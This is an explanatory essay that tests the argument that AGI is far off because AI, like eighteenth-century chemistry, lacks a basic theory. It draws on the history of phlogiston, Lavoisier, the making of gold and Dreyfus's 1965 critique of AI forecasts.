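# Historical analogies for AI progress, from phlogiston to flight, and what they show about timelines

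## The argument that AI is still at the stage of early chemistry

People who doubt that human-level artificial intelligence (AI) is near often compare the field with chemistry in the mid-eighteenth century, when practitioners had good recipes but a wrong theory. Their pre-chemistry argument is that AI, like chemistry then, has no basic theory and so must be far from its goal. "Pre-chemistry" here means the study of matter before the French chemist Antoine Lavoisier reformed it in the 1770s and 1780s, including alchemy and the more sober chemistry of his older contemporaries.

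Chemists in 1750 could reliably test the purity of gold, separate silver from lead, distil spirits and strong acids, and make glass, soap, dyes and gunpowder, but they could explain very little of this. Their leading theory was that burning bodies and rusting metals give off a substance called phlogiston, which does not exist. Their practical skill would not have helped them predict how long it would take to turn another metal into gold. They might have thought it needed only one more good recipe, or that it was impossible, but physicists did it in the twentieth century with nuclear reactions, which nobody in 1750 could have imagined.

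AI engineers build systems that write working software and answer questions in most academic subjects. They know their methods work, but they have no theory of intelligence that explains why or predicts where the methods will stop working. If the parallel with early chemistry holds, their sense of how much remains to be done deserves about as much trust as that of a chemist in 1750.

### The terms

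Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means an AI system that can do essentially all the intellectual work people can do. Exact definitions vary. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, use the term for systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), set a stricter test for its panel of experts and skilled forecasters. A commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The choice of definition can greatly change the forecast date. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey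 of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116, 69 years later, for the full automation of labour.

Early chemistry also appears in a different objection, which is to the concept of AGI itself. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, likens general intelligence to phlogiston, an outmoded concept that refers to nothing real, in a remark that opens 4gravitons' *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* (2025). If Vallor is right, the question of when AGI will arrive has no good answer. People who make the pre-chemistry argument accept that AGI is a real goal and doubt only that anyone is close to it.

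An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Careful forecasters give probabilities over a range of years, because a single year hides how sure they are. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. Assuming that this happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying these chances by 80% gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The overall chance therefore passes 50% in the late 2050s, later than the median year of 2050, which assumes that AGI arrives.

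Forecasters often produce timelines by trend extrapolation, which means extending a measured past rate of change. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives a simple example using "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading AI companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, estimates that the present uplift is 2 and that uplift minus one doubles every five months. He expects an uplift of about 20 at the point where a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than give up AI for coding. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. Such a forecast depends on its inputs and on the rate holding.

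In the 1960s, the historian of science Thomas Kuhn began using "paradigm" to mean the shared theory, methods and standard examples that guide a field at a given time. AI researchers use the word more loosely, for a family of techniques. In this looser sense, deep learning, which trains many-layered networks of simple units on large amounts of data, is a paradigm, and so are large language models (LLMs), the deep-learning systems behind today's chatbots, which learn mostly from text.

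A missing idea is a discovery that has not yet been made and that present methods would need to reach AGI. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* lists six problems that would require such discoveries: hierarchical planning, continual learning (continuing to learn after training ends), learning from video, data efficiency, generalization and reliability. A field can be missing ideas without needing a whole new paradigm. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), describes two prominent critics of LLMs who disagree on whether AI needs one. Yann LeCun thinks the first AGIs may still be deep-learning systems, though not LLMs, while Gary Marcus expects a combination of deep learning with something else.

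### The argument, premise by premise

With these terms in hand, the pre-chemistry argument runs as follows.

1. Chemistry without its basic theory was far from its goal.
2. AI today likewise lacks a basic theory of intelligence.
3. Lacking the theory is what keeps a field from its goal.
4. The chemical case is a fair guide to other fields.

Therefore, AGI is far off.

Premise 1 is a historical claim, and it needs to specify a goal. Most people who draw the comparison are thinking of making gold, though chemists of the period had many other aims, some much easier to achieve. The premise also needs a definition of "basic theory". The natural one is an account that lets practitioners predict what will succeed or fail, instead of finding out by trial.

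Premise 2 concerns the present state of AI. A writer in ACM Queue, a magazine for software engineers, says that nobody yet has a full theory of what intelligence is or how it arises. Someone can accept this and still be impressed by what AI systems do, just as chemists in 1750 could make good acids without a full theory of chemistry.

Premise 3 contains the argument's causal claim. Chemists in 1750 lacked a correct theory and were far from making gold, but those two facts don't show that the first caused the second. The inference from "AI lacks a theory" to "AI is far from its goal" works only if the lack of a theory was what held chemistry back, and if it holds back other fields in the same way.

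If premise 3 is true of every field without exception, premises 2 and 3 yield the conclusion without premise 4, and chemistry is only an illustration. But people seldom believe premise 3 on independent grounds. They believe it because of what happened in chemistry, and perhaps in a few other sciences, and premise 4 justifies applying that lesson to AI. It claims that one episode, in one science, over a particular couple of centuries, is evidence about a field with different tools, different funding and a different kind of goal.

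### What "far" can mean

The conclusion that AGI is far off can also mean at least three different things: that AGI is many years away, that many ideas are missing, or that nobody knows how much remains.

The number of missing ideas does not by itself determine how long it will take to find them. If *n* ideas are missing and researchers find them one after another, at an average rate of *r* per year, the expected wait is *n*/*r* years. Ten missing ideas would take an expected five years at two discoveries a year, while a single idea of a kind that turns up on average once in fifty years would take an expected fifty.

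The history of AI has real cases of both kinds. Alexander lists the landmark discoveries on the way to modern LLMs. The multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network with several layers, dates from 1967 on his list, and the next entry is modern deep learning in 2010. The later entries are closer together: the transformer, the network design behind LLMs, in 2017; chatbots trained on human ratings of their answers in 2022; and models that reason through a problem in writing before they answer in 2024. By this count, modern deep learning was one idea and 43 years away in 1967, while a chatbot that reasons in writing was three ideas and about seven years away at the start of 2017. The list is coarse, though. It leaves out backpropagation, the standard procedure for training networks with several layers, which caught on in the 1980s, and a finer count would put several steps into those 43 years.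 It would probably add steps after 2017 too, but they would still fall within the same seven years.

Ignorance affects the spread of a forecast more than its centre. Suppose two forecasters both have a median of fifty years from now for AGI. One is certain of the date, and so gives AGI no chance of arriving in the next ten years. The other has no idea when it will arrive and spreads the probability evenly over the coming century, which gives it a 10% chance in the same ten years. Both might say that AGI is "far off", but their forecasts have very different implications for anyone deciding what to prepare for this decade.

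In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (TsviBT, 2023), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a researcher who works on reducing existential risk from AI, thinks that some significant ideas are missing, though he does not know how many. He tentatively gives a 3–10% chance of AGI in the next 10 to 15 years, another 40–45% in the 45 or so years after that, and a median around 2075. He suggests modeling the timeline with a mixture of Erlang distributions. An Erlang distribution describes the wait until the *n*th event when events arrive at random at a steady average rate, and mixing several of them allows for not knowing *n*. He sets a higher bar for AGI than most people do, requiring a system that affects the world as humanity does, by figuring out how to figure things out.

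In *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), a written debate with the AI researcher Abram Demski, Benson-Tilsen argued without the chemistry analogy that, before one looks at the evidence, AGI is probably "a rather long way off". He reasoned that general intelligence probably requires several algorithmic ideas, and that a given piece of silicon does not contain them by default, any more than a pile of steel happens to be a bridge. Demski agreed that ideas are needed, though he expected them to be easier to find, and he did not think it followed that AGI is far off. He asked whether the same reasoning was supposed to show that bridges are a long way off, since people are trying to build bridges and that changes the odds. Benson-Tilsen had partly allowed for this by adding that humans can come up with the ideas given time, though not many of them in a couple of years.

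The later steps of his argument derive a timeline from ignorance. Nobody has strong evidence that most of the ideas are already in hand, he argued, so forecasters should take a fairly uninformed stance, which implies timelines that are "smeared out, aka 'long'". Such timelines place much of their probability in distant decades but leave some on the next few years, as his own 3–10% does. The roboticist Rodney Brooks connects ignorance and timelines differently in *An Analogy For The State Of AI*. He likens human-level intelligence to the Moon as seen by people who have only winged aircraft, and expects it to stay out of reach "for a long, long time", though he adds that nobody knows for how long. The claim that the wait will be long and the claim that nobody knows its length need separate support.

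In each of these senses, chemistry in 1750 was far from making gold, so the comparison alone doesn't show which of them applies to AI.

### Why the question matters now

Forecasts published in 2026 lie far apart. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, meaning AI more competent than any human expert, in 2027, while the researcher Ege Erdil puts the median date for full automation at 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts give about a one-in-five chance that their panel will not agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Much of this disagreement may be about history. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that the prominent debates over AI's future are fundamentally philosophical disputes about how technology changes, more than disputes about the technologies themselves. Sarma and colleagues,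 however, think that historical analogies have limited value here because AGI has no precedent. A government that accepts the pre-chemistry argument will discount the early dates and prepare slowly, and if those dates are correct it will have almost no time left. Wrongly accepting the early dates also does harm, because, as TsviBT points out, a project that would help only in thirty years gets no money when funders all expect AGI within ten.

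## How chemistry got from phlogiston to the making of gold

Whether premise 1 of the pre-chemistry argument is true depends on what chemists were trying to do, and popular accounts of the period are partly wrong about this. By 1750 most chemists in France and England had stopped trying to make gold, though not because of any new theory.

### What alchemists sought and what they could do

Seventeenth-century writers did not separate alchemy from chemistry. Historians now often use the old spelling "chymistry" for the combined field, which covered medicines, pigments, acids and metals as well as chrysopoeia, the attempt to turn base metals into gold. *An Introduction to Chemical Knowledge in the Early Modern World* (Eddy, Mauskopf and Newman, 2014) describes chymistry as a serious experimental enterprise and counts Isaac Newton, Robert Boyle, Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz and John Locke among those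 deeply involved in chrysopoeia.

The alchemists had reasons to expect success. On a common view, all metals were combinations of two principles, "mercury" and "sulphur", which stood for qualities such as heaviness and fluidity more than for the elements that now have those names. Nature made gold by combining them in the right way, and alchemists hoped to do the same. A review in Books and Culture compares the philosophers' stone, the substance alchemists most wanted to prepare, to a modern catalyst, because it was supposed to help the combination along.

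Alchemists were skilled in the laboratory. According to the history-of-science magazine Distillations, they could even dissolve gold in acid and recover it. Such work led some of them to a sort of "chymical atomism", as Eddy and colleagues call it. These alchemists treated certain substances as indivisible in practice because they could recover them from mixtures that looked uniform. Lavoisier later defined an element similarly, as a substance that nobody had yet broken down.

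The historian Lawrence Principe (2015), in *Transmuting Chymistry into Chemistry*, traces how chemistry came to exclude gold-making. Wilhelm Homberg, chief chemist at the Royal Academy of Sciences in Paris from 1691 to 1715, worked on transmutation throughout his career and claimed in the Academy's own journal to have turned some mercury into gold. His work embarrassed the Academy's secretary, Bernard de Fontenelle, who was not a chemist and wanted to free the subject from its association with fraud and poisoning. In 1722 Homberg's former student Étienne-François Geoffroy read a paper at a public meeting on the tricks of false gold-makers, such as crucibles with gold hidden under a false bottom. He had copied most of it from a 1617 book whose author wanted to help fellow alchemists spot cheats, and he never claimed in it that all transmutation was fraud.

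Principe finds no experiment or theory that ended the search for a way to make gold. The theoretical objections had hardly changed since the thirteenth century, and the newer theories of matter made transmutation look easier. If all bodies consist of one universal matter, as Boyle believed, any substance should be convertible into any other. Principe offers the concern for respectability as one of several causes, and only for Paris. The search lasted longer elsewhere. The Economist's *Alchemists ancient and modern* (2011), which covers his research, reports that some respectable chemists were still trying to make gold as late as 1760.

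The comparison with AI tends to pair the goal of making gold with phlogiston theory, which came from a later generation. The theory's founders, Johann Joachim Becher and Georg Ernst Stahl, both took gold-making seriously for at least part of their careers, but the chemists Lavoisier defeated in the 1780s were mostly trying to understand air, fire, acids and salts.

### What phlogiston explained

Becher, a German physician, proposed in 1669 that things burn because they contain a "fatty earth" that escapes in the fire. Stahl, a professor of medicine at Halle, developed the idea from the 1690s onwards and named the substance phlogiston, from the Greek for "combustible".

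Chemists could use phlogiston to explain several processes that look quite different in the same way. They thought wood burns because it is rich in phlogiston, and that ash is what remains when the phlogiston has gone. Charcoal leaves very little ash, so they concluded that it must be nearly all phlogiston. A metal heated in air crumbles to a powder, then called a calx and now called an oxide. They thought this change, called calcination, was also a loss of phlogiston, and that rusting was a slow form of it. If a metal was a calx plus phlogiston, then heating a calx with charcoal should turn it back into metal, and smelters had been doing this for thousands of years.

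Phlogiston theory also accounted for breathing. A candle in a closed jar goes out before it has burnt up, and a mouse in a closed jar dies. The English chemist Joseph Priestley explained that the candle goes out because air can absorb only so much phlogiston. On this view, an animal breathes out phlogiston and suffocates once the air can absorb no more.

Chemists who believed in phlogiston correctly grouped burning, rusting and breathing together decades before anyone isolated oxygen, which all three processes use up. But they thought a burning body gave off phlogiston, when it actually takes in oxygen.

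### The weight of a calx

Metals get heavier when heated in air, although phlogiston theory implied that they should get lighter as they lose phlogiston. Lavoisier learnt of this weight gain early in 1772 from the chemist Guyton de Morveau, and soon found that phosphorus and sulphur also gain weight when they burn (Kusch, 2015, *Scientific Pluralism and the Chemical Revolution*).

Believers in phlogiston had several explanations for why a metal gains weight when it loses phlogiston. Jean Pierre Chardenon, a physician in Dijon, suggested in 1762 that phlogiston buoys up the bodies that contain it, as corks buoy up a fishing net, so a metal without it weighs more. Only a few people entertained the idea of negative weight, according to Chang's *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*, though textbooks often present it as the standard reply. The more common explanation was that the metal takes in something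 heavier from the air as it loses phlogiston. Lavoisier held this view for a while. In three sealed notes that he left with the Academy, he first proposed that burning phosphorus absorbs air, then that it also releases phlogiston, and finally that one could describe the process without phlogiston.

In August 1774 Priestley heated the red calx of mercury, which turns back into metal without charcoal, and collected the gas it gave off. By his own test for the quality of air, it was four to five times better than ordinary air. He reasoned that the calx had become mercury again by drawing phlogiston out of the air in the vessel, and that the remaining air had so little phlogiston that it could absorb a great deal from a burning candle. He named it "dephlogisticated air". The Swedish pharmacist Carl Wilhelm Scheele had isolated the same gas by 1772 but did not publish until 1777.

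Lavoisier repeated the work with mercury and measured both directions of the change. In his 1789 textbook, he describes putting four ounces of mercury in a long-necked flask that opened under a bell jar, which enclosed the metal with about 50 cubic inches of air. He kept the mercury close to boiling for twelve days. Red specks appeared on the second day, multiplied for four or five days, and then stopped forming. When the vessels had cooled, between 42 and 43 cubic inches of air remained, a loss of about a sixth. The remaining air put out a candle and suffocated animals within seconds.

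He then collected the red powder, which weighed 45 grains, and heated it more strongly in a small retort. It gave 41½ grains of mercury and 7 or 8 cubic inches of a gas in which a candle burned with dazzling brightness. When he mixed this gas with the 42 cubic inches left over from the first stage, he got something very like ordinary air again.

The powder lost 3½ grains on turning back into mercury, which is close to the weight of the gas it released. Lavoisier estimated that the gas weighed about half a grain per cubic inch, so 7 or 8 cubic inches would weigh 3½ to 4 grains. In a similar experiment, 100 grains of iron gained 35 grains on burning, while the air lost 70 cubic inches, which would also weigh 35 grains. The match in any single trial was perhaps less close, because Lavoisier warns that he sometimes combines two or three trials in one description. He named the gas oxygen, meaning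 "acid-former", because he believed all acids contain it.

### Was phlogiston dropped too early?

These weighings made phlogiston unnecessary but did not rule it out, since a substance with little or no weight could have escaped unnoticed. The theory had perhaps its best success in 1783, when Priestley identified phlogiston with "inflammable air", now called hydrogen. He predicted that lead calx heated in this gas would absorb it and become lead. When he tried it, the gas dwindled and lead appeared.

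Lavoisier found another explanation after Henry Cavendish showed that inflammable air (hydrogen) and dephlogisticated air (oxygen) produce water when exploded together. If water is a compound of the two, the hydrogen in Priestley's jar had taken oxygen from the calx and formed water. Priestley had missed the water because he did the experiment over water, and he found some when he repeated it over mercury. In 1785 Lavoisier staged a public demonstration in which he passed steam over hot iron in a gun barrel, and he announced that a pound of water contains 0.86866273 of a pound of oxygen. The modern figure is about 0.888, so only the first of his eight decimal places was correct, but he still impressed many of his colleagues.

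Cavendish was not convinced. He kept water as an element and proposed that inflammable air is water with extra phlogiston and dephlogisticated air is water that lacks it. If W stands for water and φ for phlogiston, his explosion becomes

(W + φ) + (W − φ) = 2W.

A metal, in the same notation, is an earth E plus phlogiston. Its calcination is

(E + φ) + (W − φ) = E + W,

so the calx is heavier than the metal because it has gained water. Lavoisier would write the same reaction as metal plus oxygen. Anyone can translate between the two systems by reading "metal" as E + φ and "oxygen" as W − φ, and weighing alone cannot decide between them. Cavendish made this point himself in 1784, and added that phlogiston explained the phenomena "at least as well" as Lavoisier's theory did.

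Chang, a philosopher of science, uses cases like this to argue that the evidence of the 1780s did not settle the matter. Lavoisier also made large errors. He was sure that hydrochloric acid contained oxygen, which it does not. He also thought that the heat of a fire comes from a weightless fluid, caloric, which oxygen gas releases as it condenses. This theory had trouble explaining gunpowder, which burns without any gas around it. In a later book, which Kusch summarises, Chang goes further and argues that chemists should have kept both theories. Phlogiston explained some of what we now explain with energy and electrons, and he thinks that a surviving phlogiston school would have reached those ideas sooner.

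Kusch replies that there was no single phlogiston theory to preserve. Stahl, Priestley, Cavendish and the Irish chemist Richard Kirwan meant different things by the word. More than two dozen authors had connected phlogiston with electricity, but they disagreed about what either was. The leading expert on the connection, Martinus van Marum, adopted Lavoisier's system in 1785 because he found it more useful for his electrical research. Kusch also points out that chemists had reason to trust Lavoisier's measurements, whereas Priestley never got stable results when he tried to settle questions by weight. In France, 69 authors had publicly accepted the main points of the new theory by the end of the 1790s, and six were still resisting it after 1789.

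Kusch seems to me to have the better argument about whether chemists were right to switch. But that would not rescue premise 1, because the dispute doesn't change what the phlogiston chemists achieved in practice. They isolated hydrogen, oxygen and chlorine while holding a wrong theory, and Priestley used that theory to make a surprising prediction that came true.

### What industry did in the meantime

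Manufacturers made progress before the dispute ended. In 1746 John Roebuck, a physician and industrialist in Birmingham, began making sulphuric acid in chambers lined with lead. Earlier makers had burnt sulphur with saltpetre in glass vessels, which broke easily and could not be very large. Lead resists the acid, so Roebuck could build much larger chambers, and the acid became cheap enough for bleachers and metalworkers to use in bulk.

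Nobody at the time knew what the saltpetre did. In 1806, when the industry had been running for sixty years, the French chemists Nicolas Clément and Charles Desormes worked out that saltpetre gives off nitrogen oxides, which repeatedly carry oxygen from the air to the burnt sulphur. The explanation was still useful because it showed manufacturers that they could recover and reuse the nitrogen oxides, and Joseph Louis Gay-Lussac designed a tower for this purpose in 1827.

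Chlorine has a similar history. Scheele, who discovered it in 1774, mistook it for an acid without its phlogiston, and Lavoisier's school mistook it for an acid with extra oxygen. But Claude-Louis Berthollet showed in 1785 that it bleaches cloth, and bleachers had used it for about two decades by the time Humphry Davy argued in 1810 that it is an element.

### Gold at last

Nineteenth-century chemists developed the theory their predecessors had lacked. John Dalton gave each element its own kind of atom with its own weight, and Dmitri Mendeleev arranged the elements in a table and described some that nobody had yet found. None of this brought chemists closer to making gold, and if anything they became surer that one element could not turn into another.

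The method for making gold came from physics. Around 1901 Ernest Rutherford and Frederick Soddy found that radioactive elements change into others by themselves, and in 1919 Rutherford reported that he had changed nitrogen nuclei by bombarding them. *Alchemy by pure light* (Jowett, 2025) dates the first artificial gold to 1940, when physicists at the Harvard cyclotron fired fast neutrons at mercury. A later team in Berkeley made gold from bismuth. Making it from lead, the alchemists' favourite starting material, took longer. Gibney (2025) reports that an accelerator at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, produced gold from lead between 2002 and 2004.

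CERN's ALICE experiment then measured a new way of making gold. Lead nuclei in the Large Hadron Collider sometimes pass very close to each other without touching, and the electromagnetic field of one can knock protons and neutrons out of the other. Lead has 82 protons and gold has 79, so a lead nucleus that loses three protons becomes gold. The detectors cannot register the gold itself, so the ALICE Collaboration (2024), in *Proton emission in ultraperipheral Pb–Pb collisions at √sNN=5.02 TeV*, counted events with three emitted protons as a proxy. The paper appeared in a physics journal in 2025.

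The collaboration estimates that all the collider's experiments together made 2.9 × 10⁻¹¹ grams of gold between 2015 and 2018, or about 86 billion nuclei. At that rate, making one gram would take some 140 billion years, about ten times the age of the universe. Most of these nuclei are unstable isotopes that would decay within minutes, and as Jowett explains, they hit the beam pipe long before that. The purified lead that CERN uses also costs more by weight than gold.

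| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1661 | Boyle publishes *The Sceptical Chymist* |
| 1669 | Becher proposes a "fatty earth" that escapes in burning |
| 1697 | Stahl sets out the theory more formally |
| 1722 | Geoffroy reads his paper on false gold-makers in Paris |
| 1746 | Roebuck makes sulphuric acid in lead chambers |
| 1774 | Priestley collects "dephlogisticated air" |
| 1789 | Lavoisier publishes his textbook of the new chemistry |
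| 1808 | Dalton publishes his atomic theory in full |
| 1869 | Mendeleev publishes his periodic table |
| 1875 | Chemists find gallium, the first of the elements he predicted |
| 1919 | Rutherford reports the first deliberate change of one element into another |
| 1940 | Physicists at Harvard make gold from mercury |
| 2025 | ALICE publishes its measurement of lead turning into gold |

### How far away the goal was

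How far chemistry was from its goal depends on the goal and starting year we choose. The table below uses these dates to give the wait in years for four goals and four starting points.

| Counting from | Sulphuric acid in bulk (1746) | Explaining combustion (1789) | Finding a predicted element (1875) | Making gold (1940) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boyle's book, 1661 | 85 | 128 | 214 | 279 |
| Stahl's theory, 1697 | 49 | 92 | 178 | 243 |
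| A typical phlogiston chemist, 1750 | 0 | 39 | 125 | 190 |
| Lavoisier's textbook, 1789 | 0 | 0 | 86 | 151 |

A zero means that the goal had already been reached. Other choices of starting point or goal would widen the range. Attempts to make gold go back at least to Zosimos of Panopolis, who wrote around the year 300, and counting from him gives a wait of about 1,640 years. If the goal is to make gold at a profit, no one has reached it yet.

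Premise 1 is therefore true only for some goals. A chemist of 1750 was a long way from predicting elements and needed a better theory to do it. Explaining combustion took 39 years, well within a working life. A useful chemical industry already existed. Making gold, the usual goal in the comparison with AI, has the longest wait in every row.

Gold is also the goal whose delay had least to do with the lack of a chemical theory. Of the 190 years between 1750 and 1940, 151 came after Lavoisier's textbook. Chemical reactions rearrange atoms' outer electrons and involve a few electronvolts per atom, while removing one proton from a lead nucleus takes about eight million. No furnace or acid can supply that much energy, and CERN's *ALICE detects the conversion of lead into gold at the LHC* calls chemical methods "powerless" here. A chemist of 1750 with a perfect theory of chemical reactions would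 have learnt from it only that chemistry could not make gold.

The theory did contribute indirectly. Rutherford could recognise a transmutation only because chemists had established what the elements are, so the slow growth of chemistry may account for some of the 190 years after all. A sceptic can also draw some support from the alchemists, because able experimenters believed they were close to a goal that their methods could never reach. Homberg thought he had already made a little gold, and Geoffroy thought he had made iron from materials that contained no metal.

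This differs from having an immature theory. A field without a good theory may still have methods that work, as the acid makers did, but the alchemists' recipes would not have produced gold however well the alchemists understood them. To apply the case of gold to AI, a sceptic would have to argue that present methods cannot lead to AGI however well people understand them. Premise 2 is only the claim that the theory is missing, so it does not establish this.

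## Who has compared AI with alchemy, and what they concluded

In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compared AI with alchemy, arguing that the methods of his day could not produce human-level intelligence, however long researchers kept at them. Sceptics need this claim if the case of gold is to apply to AI. Later writers have instead used the comparison to criticise how AI researchers work or to warn that AI is dangerous, and both views are consistent with expecting AGI soon.

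### Dreyfus's case against the AI of 1965

RAND hired Dreyfus as a consultant to assess its AI programme, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon led. Brey (2001) reports that Dreyfus got the work through his brother Stuart, a computer specialist at RAND, and that Newell and Simon vigorously criticised his assessment.

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), Dreyfus started from four forecasts Simon had made in 1957. Simon had predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and write music that critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. Two years before the deadline, Dreyfus looked at research on games, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. He found quick early success followed by years of little progress in the first three, and not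 even early success in pattern recognition.

The chess programs were especially weak. In 1956 a program at Los Alamos beat a beginner on a reduced six-by-six board. The program by Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw lost to a ten-year-old novice in October 1960, and Dreyfus found no improvement after that. Five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation in ten years and had learnt mainly how complicated language is.

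Dreyfus thought these failures all occurred because people process information in ways the programs did not. A chess player, for example, notices an undefended rook without checking every piece in turn, "zeroes in" on that part of the board, and only then "counts out" the possible moves. Dreyfus called the background awareness that directs the player's attention "fringe consciousness". People can also tell what is essential in a problem from what is incidental, and they can tolerate ambiguity, settling what a word means only as far as the situation requires.

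Hubert Dreyfus's best example of ambiguity came from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an expert on machine translation. A child is looking for his toy box, and the story continues, "The box was in the pen." Readers know at once that the pen is a playpen, because a toy box would not fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel argued that no imaginable program would let a computer work this out, because the computer would need to know an unlimited number of such facts about the world.

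Dreyfus argued that a digital computer can use only information that someone has made explicit and unambiguous. To predict a horse race, it would need an endless list of everything that might matter, including whether the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. He expected progress on simple formal problems, little on chess, and none on everyday language. He thought digital computers were near the limit of what they could do, and he recommended systems in which people and computers work together. In the long run, he put his hopes in non-digital machines.

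Hubert Dreyfus's "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence" refers to alchemy in its title and on its last three pages. He writes that the alchemists were so successful at distilling mercury from what looked like dirt that, even after centuries of failing to turn lead into gold, they would not believe that chemical methods cannot do it. His case rests on the record of stalled programs and on his account of human thinking, so it would be no weaker without these pages.

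Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, who edited an anthology of AI research, wrote that nobody had produced evidence of an insurmountable obstacle to machines reaching human intelligence. Dreyfus rewrote their passage in the voice of a fifteenth-century alchemist seeking the philosophers' stone. The alchemist's reasoning would have been just as good, but he would have been wrong. This one counterexample is enough to show that early success and the absence of a known obstacle do not guarantee that a field will reach its goal. It does not show that AI will fail too, and Dreyfus needed his other arguments for that.

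### What Simon and Minsky had forecast

Luke Muehlhauser (2016), a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, reviewed early AI forecasts to judge how much their failure should count against newer ones. He traced many of the early forecasts to their original texts and found that the optimism from 1956 to 1973 was real, but that some of the best-known quotations exaggerate it.

Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". In the same passage he expected people to keep their greatest comparative advantage in some manual work, some kinds of problem solving, and face-to-face services. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon meant anything like AGI.

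Marvin Minsky, a founder of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), said in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He was 33 then and died in 2016. In 1967 he went further and wrote that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation. Dreyfus was writing in 1965, so he cannot have been answering that forecast, although later accounts often present the two together. A 1970 article in *Life* magazine attributed an even bolder forecast to Minsky, that a machine would match an average human being in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article is unreliable in other ways, such as giving Alan Turing's first name as Ronald.

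Other forecasts of the period are easier to check. Dreyfus quotes the machine translation researcher Erwin Reifler, who predicted in 1957 that within about two years a device would read a whole printed page at a glance. Muehlhauser quotes the mathematician I. J. Good, who guessed in 1962 that machines would be tackling all the hardest problems of science by 1978.

| Forecast | Made in | Due by | What happened |
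|---|---|---|---|
| A computer is world chess champion (Simon) | 1957 | 1967 | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 |
| A computer proves an important new theorem (Simon) | 1957 | 1967 | A program proved the Robbins conjecture, a long-open problem in algebra, in 1996 |
| A machine reads a whole printed page (Reifler) | 1957 | 1959 | Ray Kurzweil's company unveiled a machine that read ordinary print aloud in 1976 |
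| Machines tackle all the hardest problems of science (Good) | 1962 | 1978 | It did not happen by then |
| AI is "substantially solved" (Minsky) | 1967 | The 1990s | It did not happen by then |

The first three forecasts came true, but took roughly four to ten times as long as predicted. These forecasts are famous because they failed, so they are a poor sample of what experts predict and don't justify stretching today's forecasts by the same factor.

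Experts at the time also disagreed more than the famous quotations suggest. Muehlhauser cites a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, in which 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years. By most definitions of AGI, the last and largest group was right.

Muehlhauser's findings also weaken a common sceptical argument, that researchers have promised human-level AI in every generation and have always been wrong. He thinks the boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists to narrow tasks. In the collection of forecasts he examined, only three made by individuals between 1971 and 1992 concern anything like human-level AI. The record up to 1992 therefore contains one clear cycle of optimism and disappointment about human-level AI.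 That is still evidence against trusting enthusiasts, but much weaker evidence than several independent failures would be.

### How well Dreyfus did

Muehlhauser had expected to side with Dreyfus's detractors. After reading the paper, he judged that its criticisms of 1960s AI were "largely correct, for roughly the right reasons". He thinks he would have found it compelling at the time, but admits he cannot know how it would have read without hindsight.

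Dreyfus was right about the pace. None of the four forecasts had come true by November 1967, when Simon's ten years ran out. He deserves only modest credit for this alone, because anyone who always says AGI is not coming soon will be right every year until it arrives. But unlike a habitual doubter, Dreyfus gave specific reasons, which can also be checked.

Dreyfus's reasons hold up best for language and vision. He quoted the pattern-recognition researchers Oliver Selfridge and Ulric Neisser, who complained that no program of the time could come up with its own features for telling patterns apart, so programmers had to supply them. Deep learning later succeeded largely because its networks learn such features from data. Dreyfus also quoted with approval Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who guessed that pattern recognition and translation might need a computer in which no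 single component has a simple, easily described function. That description almost fits a modern neural network.

But Shannon and Dreyfus both expected this would take a new kind of computer, whereas today's neural networks are programs that run on digital ones. Muehlhauser defends Dreyfus by saying that Dreyfus used words loosely, and that by "digital computer" he meant one programmed with the symbolic methods of the 1960s. This reading fits some of Dreyfus's passages better than others. Dreyfus accepted that a digital computer could in principle simulate the brain's physical processes, but said this would take far too long, and he looked to "non-digital automata" for real intelligence. He did not foresee that a digital program might learn from examples without simulating a brain in any detail.

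Dreyfus's clearest mistake was about chess. He argued that any rule for ignoring unpromising moves would sometimes discard the winning one, so there would always be games that people could win and machines could not. Mac Hack, a program written at MIT, beat him in 1967. He had allowed that only experiment could show how far brute force would go. In 1997 Deep Blue defeated Kasparov, the world champion, by examining some 200 million positions a second, which is counting out on an enormous scale with no fringe consciousness.

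Two other claims have since proved wrong. Today's chatbots have no trouble with the "box in the pen" example. Dreyfus also later argued that a mechanical arm controlled by a digital computer could not be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong, an argument that Minsky's colleague Seymour Papert mocked in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). Such robots now play against people.

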